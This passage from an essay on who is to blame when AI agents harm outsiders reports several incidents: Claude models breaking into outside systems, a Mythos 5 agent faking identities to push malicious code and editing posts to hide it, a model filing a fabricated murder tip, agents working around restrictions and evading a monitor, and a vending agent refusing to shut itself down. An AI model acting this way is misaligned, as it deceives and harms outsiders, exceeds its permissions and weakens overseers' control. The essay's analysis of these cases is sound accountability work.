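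Anthropic believed in July, and still believes, that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended instead of having an open connection. By September it had changed its view of whether the false prompt excuses what the models did, and thought that it mostly does not.

### The replication and its limits

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulation. It gave each model a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. The researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

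| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Anthropic emphasises that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5. The table supports this, but not the July post's suggestion that more advanced models respond more appropriately. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had somewhat lower rates than either newer model. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of an improving trend.

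The percentages are an unreliable guide to ordinary use. An AI auditor ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that some or all of the environment was fake. Anthropic thinks that aggressive behaviour is worrying even then, because a model can't always tell a simulation from reality, but this is a less serious charge than knowingly attacking a stranger.

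The reruns have their own weaknesses. They start partway through a transcript, so the model may be continuing misbehaviour that is already there. AI graders classified most of the results, and people checked only some of them. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of unspoken doubt, but describes the results as weak and inconclusive.

The replication also can't divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular, because it compared models but not environments.

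### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and had the developers' filters switched off, to measure what the models could do in the hands of a capable attacker. What happened in this case therefore can't be excused as a misunderstanding about internet access.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines. An agent running Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

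AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Its totals imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. AISI chose the exercise, allowed internet access and left out filters for both models, so the gap suggests that the model mattered a great deal. If the two models had been equally prone to this behaviour and the runs independent, a gap this wide would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time.

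The runs weren't independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used these. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. In the extreme case, one run went wrong by itself and led the other eight to do the same. The fair comparison would then be 1 run in 43 against 1 in 35, which is almost no difference. The truth probably lies between this case and full independence, but the totals aren't enough to determine where.

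In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, AISI is responsible for part of the gap between the two models. But the faulty prompts can't explain all the misbehavior, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

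Mythos 5 still stood out in Anthropic's replication, where the simulated runs presumably couldn't leave anything behind for each other. This supports the view that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, but the replication did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't confirm the gap between the two companies' models.

AISI accepted a good deal of responsibility for the setup. It wrote that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because, it explained, such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Both AISI and Anthropic had thus left a limit out of their prompts and relied on another party's work to supply it, AISI on the developer's training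 and Anthropic on Irregular's environment.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a public Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The model had invented this, and the page didn't contain a description. The police system flagged the submission as spam, so the tip never reached homicide investigators.

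Anthropic held every role in this case, having trained the model, built the automated test and chosen the task, which was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions*, says that it had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The report adds that Claude seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

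Anthropic again attributes the failure to both the setup and the model. The list of rules had a gap, and the model handled it badly. A person given the same list would hardly need a rule against posing as a murder witness, so the model showed poor judgement even if it didn't intend to deceive. If someone else had run the experiment, they and Anthropic could have argued over whether the setup or the model mattered more. That question makes no difference to the police here, because Anthropic is responsible for both.

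The response was no faster with one organisation in charge. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic's report gives October 8. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). After the July discoveries, by contrast, Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted affected organisations within three days, although the earliest incident dated from April.

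The tip was one of several cases in the October report, on which Anthropic briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form. In another case, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. It has turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring works.

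### Accepting the fixes and accepting the blame

In its July post, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to the break-ins but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It described this as part of "a blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, a practice from software engineering, a team reconstructs how something failed without looking for a culprit, so that people will be honest about their own part.

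The sentence applies to the fixes, and "as if" implies that Anthropic does not think it was solely responsible. Anthropic accepted the duty to put things right, which is part of what answerability requires, but left open whether it deserved blame. The sentence also has no clear bearing on who should compensate the organisations that Claude broke into, so Anthropic could stand by it and still ask Irregular to share the cost of a claim.

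A blameless review makes sense among colleagues who need to learn from each other's mistakes, but it is less useful to outsiders, who may want to know which firm was careless. The September assessment is more useful to them because it identifies a training decision that Anthropic made and now regrets.

### Whose account to trust

Each account comes from a party with interests to protect. Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits from an explanation that centres on the harness. Irregular's customers are AI labs, so it would be awkward for the firm to say publicly that a customer's model was reckless. It also waited to release its statement until all the customers concerned had commented publicly. AISI's purpose is to find dangerous behaviour in models, and its report presents a failure of its own containment partly as a success by describing the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour"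 it exists to uncover.

These interests affect how much weight each statement deserves, though they don't make the accounts false. The most credible statements are those that hurt the party making them, such as Anthropic's finding that its models were reckless, AISI's admission about monitoring, and Irregular's admission that its check on the invented company name had failed. Claims that favour the speaker need outside evidence. Anthropic's early counts, for example, turned out to be too low. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, independent investigators also found that the rogue activity of OpenAI's agents went further than the company had first disclosed.

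In July, Anthropic claimed that its usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. A week later, Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and reported tests of its filters. The filters would have stopped all three original incidents, but the prompt, which described a hacking exercise, triggered them almost at once. They also flagged more than 40% of the turns when the researchers tested the models' actions alone. The claim was therefore correct, though filters this strict would have ended the exercise before it began. Another Anthropic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

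Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed strange activity before July 23, whether either firm had kept logs of the network traffic, and whose job it was to review them. The answers matter because blame depends partly on what each party knew. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that in late May an internal team had observed its models communicating without authorisation but had not escalated the matter.

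METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is best placed to answer such questions. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also plans to have METR review its own case. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation.

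METR's other recent work for Anthropic shows why the terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions. In the investigation of the break-ins, the evidence that matters most to Irregular and the affected organisations, such as network logs and messages between the two firms, is also the kind a company would normally regard as confidential.

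## Fault: what each party could control and foresee

Both Anthropic and AISI defended themselves partly by saying what they had not known or expected. This matters because blame normally requires some control over what happened and some foresight of it. Since 2004, philosophers have debated whether anyone has enough control or foresight to be blamed when a machine causes harm.

### The responsibility-gap argument

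A responsibility gap is a supposed case in which a machine causes harm and nobody deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term. The argument applies to the false quote in the coffee shop case as follows.

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. No person had both control over the agent's lie and foresight of it.
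3. The agent cannot deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the lie.

Matthias argues that an operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual can predict what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This scheme doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing a missed meeting that costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, however well it is engineered. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept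 harms for which nobody is responsible.

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He thought it unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a choice neither controlled, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that developers, deployers and users all lack complete control over what an agent does.

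Blame doesn't usually require complete control. If someone lends a car to a drunk friend who then crashes it, we still blame the lender, even though the lender wasn't driving. The first premise is plausible only if it requires a reasonable amount of control and foresight, but this makes the second premise much harder to defend.

### Foreseeing lies without foreseeing this lie

A party can be at fault for harm it couldn't predict in detail if it could foresee harm of that kind. A driver who speeds past a school is at fault for hitting a child, even though the driver couldn't predict which child would step into the road. Likewise, the parties aren't excused just because they couldn't have predicted that the agent would tell this particular wholesaler about an $8 offer.

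Suppose the lab's tests show that its model invents a rival offer in 2% of negotiations, and the shop's agent will negotiate 100 times in three months. If the negotiations are independent, the chance of at least one false offer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Anyone who knows the rate should expect a false offer, even though the research group can't tell which email will contain it.

If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of a lie over 100 negotiations would be only 0.1%, and the research group could reasonably say it had not expected one. But if the lab's customers' agents conduct a million negotiations a month, the lab should expect about ten false offers a month, so it can foresee harm that each customer can reasonably ignore.

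The lab is also better able to foresee its product's behaviour than Matthias's lift manufacturer. A model in a shop like this one usually doesn't change during the three months. The agent's accumulated notes and old emails affect its behaviour, but the lab can test the same model in thousands of practice negotiations before selling access. Matthias's argument applies better to an agent that keeps training on its own sales results.

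Some harms will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that such harms are neither new nor a serious problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society accepts this if the makers kept the risk as low as technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable but question the comparison with bridges, because bridge engineering has established standards of care, whereas the standards for AI are still in dispute. They also object to letting technical experts set the standard. They note that courts have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions when judging medical negligence, because a profession's opinion may reflect its own interests.

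The coffee shop shows that feasibility is only partly a technical matter. The lab could eliminate false offers by training its model never to negotiate, but few shops would then want it. How much usefulness a lab should give up for honesty depends on other people's interests as well as its own. Anthropic faced this kind of choice when it released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, which lacked the training on impossible tasks.

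### Blame for the decision to deploy

Even if nobody controlled the lie when the agent wrote it, somebody decided to put the agent in that position. We blame a drunk driver who couldn't brake in time for the earlier decision to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the same reasoning to AI. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon into a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills, and a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road whose behaviour nobody could predict well enough. On this view, unpredictability can be a reason for blame when the decision-maker knew about it.

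Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote. He writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without a proper warning, though there may have been no safer system to sell. He also considers having a person check the machine's decisions. He rejects this in his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, because the check would require one.

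Neither reply helps the research group much, because the group could have used simulated wholesalers, as Andon Labs did in its vending tests, or asked someone to read the outgoing emails. Reading a dozen supplier emails a day takes a few minutes and requires no special training. Matthias's reply is stronger for agents that act too quickly for anyone to check, or that do work no available person could judge.

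Blame extends to an earlier decision only if whoever made it could have foreseen that kind of harm at the time. The first group to run a shop agent might not have imagined that it would invent quotes, but a group that started after Andon Labs published its results would have no such excuse. AISI criticized its own earlier decision on these grounds when it admitted that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

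Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that blaming technology developers in this way is more controversial, since they have less power over management decisions. This may protect an individual engineer at the lab from blame, but not the lab as a company, because it decided to release the model.

If we look at earlier decisions, several people seem to be to blame in the shop case. Kiener (2025) argues more generally that AI poses a real challenge for responsibility, but that the challenge is an abundance of responsible agents rather than a gap in responsibility.

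The philosopher John Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because people face tragic choices that they might do better to leave to a machine. His argument might apply to deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, but it doesn't apply to lying to a coffee wholesaler to save $200.

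### Whether the agent can deserve blame

The third premise has wide support but isn't settled. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if it can make its own commitments and be the author of what it does, and that models like those behind today's AI agents don't meet this condition. Porter and colleagues also deny that an AI system is a moral agent.

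In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap, so he rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. For instance, people might treat correcting a machine's behaviour as holding it to account.

Even if Tigard is right, little changes for the coffee shop. The lab would have to correct the agent, and retraining the model would not give the wholesaler an explanation for the lie or its money back. The lab, the software firm and the research group could still be at fault even if the agent is to blame.

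Companies sometimes talk as if it would. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers mean a system that works without a prompt at every step. Moral philosophers, following Kant, mean a person who acts on principles they have thought about and accepted. The shop agent is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. If the research group says the agent "acted autonomously", it draws attention away from the people who chose the goal and the permissions.

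### An employee, a dog and an AI agent

A comparison with a human assistant helps to show what follows if the agent isn't to blame. If the research group had given her the same profit target and she had invented the $8 offer, most of the blame would be hers, because she would have known that lying was wrong and could have refused. The group would deserve some too if it had put her under unreasonable pressure or ignored earlier lies.

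If a dog bites a customer, it makes no sense to blame the dog. Whether the owner deserves blame depends on what they knew about the dog and whether it was on a lead.

Any blame for an AI agent's misconduct belongs to people, as it does with a dog, but those people have more control than a dog's owner. A developer deliberately shapes a model's dispositions and can test exact copies of it before any customer uses it. A user can often forbid a specific act in a single sentence, which no dog could understand, though such instructions don't always work. *CoffeeBench* used an instruction of this kind to stop simulated firms from inflating their revenue.

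The agent resembles the employee in how it appears to outsiders. People can see a dog coming and keep their distance, but the wholesaler received an ordinary business email and had no reason to be careful.

### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

When the human assistant lies, her free choice comes between the research group's profit target and the wholesaler's loss. Lawyers and philosophers call this intervening agency, and it can reduce or remove the earlier party's responsibility. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite the legal theorists Hart and Honoré's observation that people tend to prioritize free and deliberate human actions when identifying the cause of a harm.

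The research group might argue that its agent chose to lie just as freely. This argument conflicts with the third premise. If the agent isn't free enough to deserve blame, it is hard to see why its choice is free enough to relieve anyone else of blame. The group could avoid the conflict by saying the agent deserves blame, but would then need to explain what blaming the agent involves.

Even when a person freely chooses to cause harm, someone else can share responsibility for it. If a security guard leaves a warehouse unlocked and a thief robs it, the guard shares responsibility because preventing theft was the guard's job. Likewise, a false email doesn't relieve a party of responsibility if that party's task included preventing such emails.

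An event that nobody chose can also weaken the link. If an arsonist's fire goes out and lightning later restarts it, the arsonist seems less responsible for the damage because the lightning was so unlikely. An agent's behaviour could be just as unlikely. If the shop agent had started buying racehorses, the research group could fairly call it a freak event. But bluffing about a rival's price is a common temptation in haggling, and models have done it in tests.

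A free human act might also break the chain of causation elsewhere in the shop case. If a competitor hides an instruction to lie in an email to the agent, the research group's share of the blame falls sharply because the competitor acted deliberately. The software firm may still deserve criticism if its scaffold treated strangers' emails as orders.

The research group's decision also stands between the lab and the harm. The group freely chose to use the lab's model for profit, with real wholesalers and without a rule about honesty. The doctrine of intervening agency therefore gives the lab a better defence than it gives the group. The more ordinary the group's decision was, the weaker the lab's defence is. A lab that sells its model for business use should expect customers to set profit targets, but perhaps not to remove every check the lab recommends.

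### Control and foresight in the coffee shop

| Party | What it could control | What it could foresee | What might excuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Training against deception, and whether to release the model | How often the model bluffs in test negotiations | It tested thoroughly, found bluffing to be rare and published the rate |
| Software firm | Whether emails wait for approval | That some of the models it supports make false statements | It required approval by default, and the research group turned this off |
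| Research group | The goal, the instructions and the choice of real wholesalers | That a real business would rely on the emails | It followed the lab's advice, forbade lying and checked the emails |

The gap argument looks stronger than it is because knowledge and control are split between the parties, so each can truthfully say it lacked one of them. The lab didn't decide to email the wholesaler, and the research group didn't know how often the model bluffed.

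But the lab can pass on what it knows with almost no effort, and the research group can ask. The lab deserves blame if it knew about the bluffing and kept quiet, but if it published the rate and the research group didn't read it, the group's ignorance is its own fault. Failing to foresee a problem excuses a party only if it took reasonable steps to find out. The same test applies to the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access.

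A gap in responsibility is still possible. Suppose the lab tested for bluffing and found none, and the software firm required approval for emails. Suppose also that a member of the research group read the false quote, looked for the rival's offer and found a convincing message from a fraudster. Then nobody on the shop's side did anything wrong. The result is an unlucky accident of a familiar kind, as it would be if a human assistant had written the email.

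### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

More often, each party did something slightly wrong, and together these mistakes made the lie likely. The lab mentioned the bluffing rate deep in a long document, the software firm copied its competitors by sending emails automatically, and the research group wrote its instructions in a hurry.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 work on public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the problem predates machine learning, since large organisations can produce harms that no single member intended or controlled. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and sank, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failures throughout the company, but the manslaughter prosecutions collapsed because it was hard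 to prove that the danger had been obvious to any particular defendant.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on Nissenbaum to warn that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it "loses its bite". *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about chatbots that give personal advice, describes how this happens. No party controls the exact output, so each can cite the system's complexity to play down its own part. The paper calls this mutual deflection.

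However, a small fault is still a fault, even if others committed similar ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of pollution, where it may make little sense to hold each person legally liable for a tiny share, but we can still criticise people for their part. In the coffee shop case, modest criticism of three organisations fits the facts better than severe criticism of one or no criticism at all.

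Sometimes one person takes the blame instead of several parties sharing it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The safety driver took the blame in this way for the fatal Uber crash in Arizona.

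Whether it is fair to blame the researcher assigned to watch the shop agent's outbox depends on what the job involved. If the agent sent ten emails a day and the researcher could hold any of them, missing the false quote was careless. If it sent 2,000 a day and the researcher saw only the subject lines, the researcher had almost no control despite being called a supervisor, and the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

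### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The wholesaler lost $200, so if the lab pays $120 in compensation, the others owe at most $80 between them. Blame has no such fixed total, although people often speak of sharing it out as if it did. How the law divides compensation is a separate matter.

Blame is different, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same loss. Suppose the lab hid tests showing that its model bluffed constantly, and the research group separately saw the agent lie to a milk supplier in the first week and carried on because profits were up. Both behaved very badly. If investigators discover the research group's conduct only after criticising the lab, they have no reason to withdraw half of that criticism, because what the lab knew and did hasn't changed.

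A party may be less responsible for an outcome when its own contribution was not enough to produce it. If the lie needed both the lab's model and the group's profit target, perhaps each party was only partly responsible for the loss. Even so, blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. If a random software fault had taken the place of the profit target, the lab's contribution would have been just as partial, and nobody would bear the rest of the blame. The lab's share therefore depends on what the lab contributed, whether or not anyone else is guilty.

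Another party's conduct can still matter indirectly. If the lab had assured the research group in writing that the model never invented quotes, the group would have had less reason to check. The group would then deserve less blame because of what it reasonably believed, not because blaming the lab leaves less blame for the group.

Shares that add up to one, such as those given by the Shapley value, therefore work for dividing a $200 bill but are a poor guide to how strongly to criticise each party. When a company is criticised, pointing to another company's fault is usually no defence of its own conduct.

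### What people do when they delegate

We have so far treated the research group's profit target as an ordinary business goal. But people may also choose vague goals because they want to profit from cheating without having to ask for it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 participants were paid for ten reported die rolls, earning one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Some reported the results themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. A second experiment with 801 people, in which delegation was optional, gave very similar results.

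| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Most people who had to spell out the lie avoided it, while most who could turn a dial towards profit did so. The result held when the test was repeated with labels that mentioned only how much to prioritise profit. The original dial ran from accuracy to profit, which could be seen as openly inviting people to trade one for the other in a way that a profit target in a shop does not.

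In a further experiment, 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as the coffee shop's research group did. Only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other humans. Across this task and a simulated tax return, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The most effective remedy was to end the user's instructions with a blunt prohibition of the specific lie. A general reminder about honesty worked less well.

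These models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones vary widely in their willingness to cheat. The stakes were only a few cents. Still, the experiments weaken the excuse that a vague goal is innocent because it doesn't mention lying. They are a reason to ask why the research group set a bare profit target, and whether it would have been comfortable writing "invent a rival offer if necessary".

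### How people assign blame

Köbis and colleagues measured requests to cheat but not how observers judge the people who make them. Carro and Lagnado asked participants from the UK and the US to read about an AI system that stole money from bank accounts, then rate how much blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
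| Told the AI to make money by hacking a bank | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to "generate money quickly" | 50 | 74 |
| Only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign | 49 | 73 |

A vague goal reduced the user's blame by 37 points and raised the AI's by 27. Köbis and colleagues found that vague goals also make people more willing to cheat through a machine. Together, these findings imply that people who want to cheat can escape some of the blame by not saying what they want. However, the findings come from separate studies, and the user in the vague version of the story had no dishonest intention.

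Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to generate money and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the human a blame rating of about 94 and the AI about 25. The human's rating was about 20 points higher than the one the AI had received for the same decision. Participants seem to think an AI makes a real choice but deserves less blame for it than a human does.

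Two more experiments are relevant to the fixed-sum question. In one, the story also included a developer who had skipped security tests. The AI's ratings stayed about the same and the user's fell, although the new story added that the user had left the system unsupervised. In the other, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. With the vague goal, blame was 79 for the tool and 70 for the model, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28.

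The user had behaved no better in either case. Participants could have given every party 100, but they behaved as though blame were limited. This helps organisations with complicated supply chains, since describing more components may make the person who started the agent look less guilty. It also suggests that observers may judge a scaffold more harshly than the model behind it simply because the scaffold acts last.

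Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, did impose a fixed total. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI and to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

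Three participants had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript. They reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

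The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third increased the victim's fault by 15 points and reduced the deployer's, although the facts of the case were the same.

Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the user or the victim. If the deployer should take on the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 73% of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI. If everyone else's share should grow in proportion, it occurred in 27% of the 95 divisions where this could be calculated. The higher figure depends on the debatable view that an AI's faults all belong to its deployer, but the lower one still includes cases like the third participant's.

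The experiment treats the deployer as a single company, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between the coffee shop's lab and its software firm. It does show that once jurors learn they can't blame the agent, some may decide that the wholesaler should have checked the $8 offer, which could reduce the wholesaler's compensation.

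## What experimenters owe people outside the experiment

The wholesaler in the coffee shop case had no say in the profit target or the choice of model, and could not opt out of an experiment it did not know about. The research group involved the wholesaler in the experiment, which is the main reason to hold experimenters responsible first when their agents harm outsiders.

### The case for starting with the experimenter

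If the research group is responsible first, the wholesaler can ask it for an explanation and the lost $200 without working out whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. The group can then try to recover the money from the lab or the software firm. This doesn't mean the group deserves the most blame. A lab that hid what it knew about bluffing may deserve much harsher criticism, but the group should still write to the wholesaler.

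The group decided to run the agent. The group's profit goal received only a 1/6 share in the Shapley calculation, but that calculation treated the experiment as given, and without the experiment nobody would have emailed the wholesaler. The group also chose the goal and was the only party that knew the wholesalers were real.

The experimenter can stop the agent at any time, but people outside the experiment usually can't. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. One of them asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal may have been sensible, since a shop that any customer could shut down wouldn't stay open long. But it leaves the power to stop the agent with the people who run it.

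The experimenters also get most of the benefit. They learn something whether or not their agent behaves well, and an agent that lies may lead to a more interesting paper. If nobody repays the wholesaler, it has in effect contributed $200 to their research.

### The investigator's duty and the bystander

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, requires everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" to make sure that the subjects' consent is genuine. It adds that this duty "may not be delegated to another with impunity". A doctor can ask a nurse to give the injections in a clinical trial but still has to answer for them. By the same reasoning, a research group can let an agent write emails but keeps its duties to the people who receive them. Delegating to an agent is, if anything, a weaker excuse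 than delegating to a nurse, because a nurse has professional duties of her own.

The Code puts the duty on each person who takes part, so two organisations that run an experiment together both owe it in full.

But it protects only research subjects, and the wholesaler may not be one. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, a human subject is someone an investigator interacts with to obtain and study information about them. The wholesaler is probably a subject if the research group is studying how wholesalers respond to AI agents, but probably isn't if the group is studying only the agent, even though the wholesaler gets the same email and loses the same $200 in both cases.

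In an earlier case, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would catch the flaws. The university's review board judged that this was not research on humans because the researchers were studying how Linux accepts changes, but the maintainers thought the researchers had experimented on them. In April 2021 a senior maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

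Medical ethicists call people in the wholesaler's position bystanders. In 2017 an ethics panel advised US health officials to hold off on infecting volunteers with the Zika virus for vaccine research. The volunteers could accept the risk to themselves, but they might pass the virus to sexual partners or, through them, to unborn children.

Researchers can't ask permission from everyone a study might affect, and research ethics doesn't require them to. The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards. These conditions are also a reasonable guide for treating bystanders. The research group would fail them, because it could have answered most of its questions with simulated wholesalers,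 and a false quote isn't a risk the wholesaler accepted by going into business. If the group did need real wholesalers, it should have checked the emails, told the wholesalers about the experiment afterwards and repaid any losses.

Most private companies that run agents with their own money have no review board and no legal duty to set one up, and neither do hobbyists. The moral reasons that led universities to create such boards still apply to both.

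### Whether observation requires non-interference

Experimenters may reply that they need to leave their agents alone, because if someone corrects every bad email, they can't learn what an unsupervised agent would do.

When an AI agent harms people outside an experiment, the experimenters usually can't excuse themselves from intervening by saying they were only observing, because the agent would not be there without them. An ornithologist who watches a wild hawk take a farmer's chicken needn't intervene, but that excuse isn't available to one who released the hawk next to the farm.

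Experimenters can also let an agent make its own decisions but prevent them from taking effect. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a customer of one of its office vending machines who pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email asking MIT to license some, and called the vending business "a B2B services company". The email failed human review and never reached MIT, but Andon Labs still learned what the agent was willing to write.

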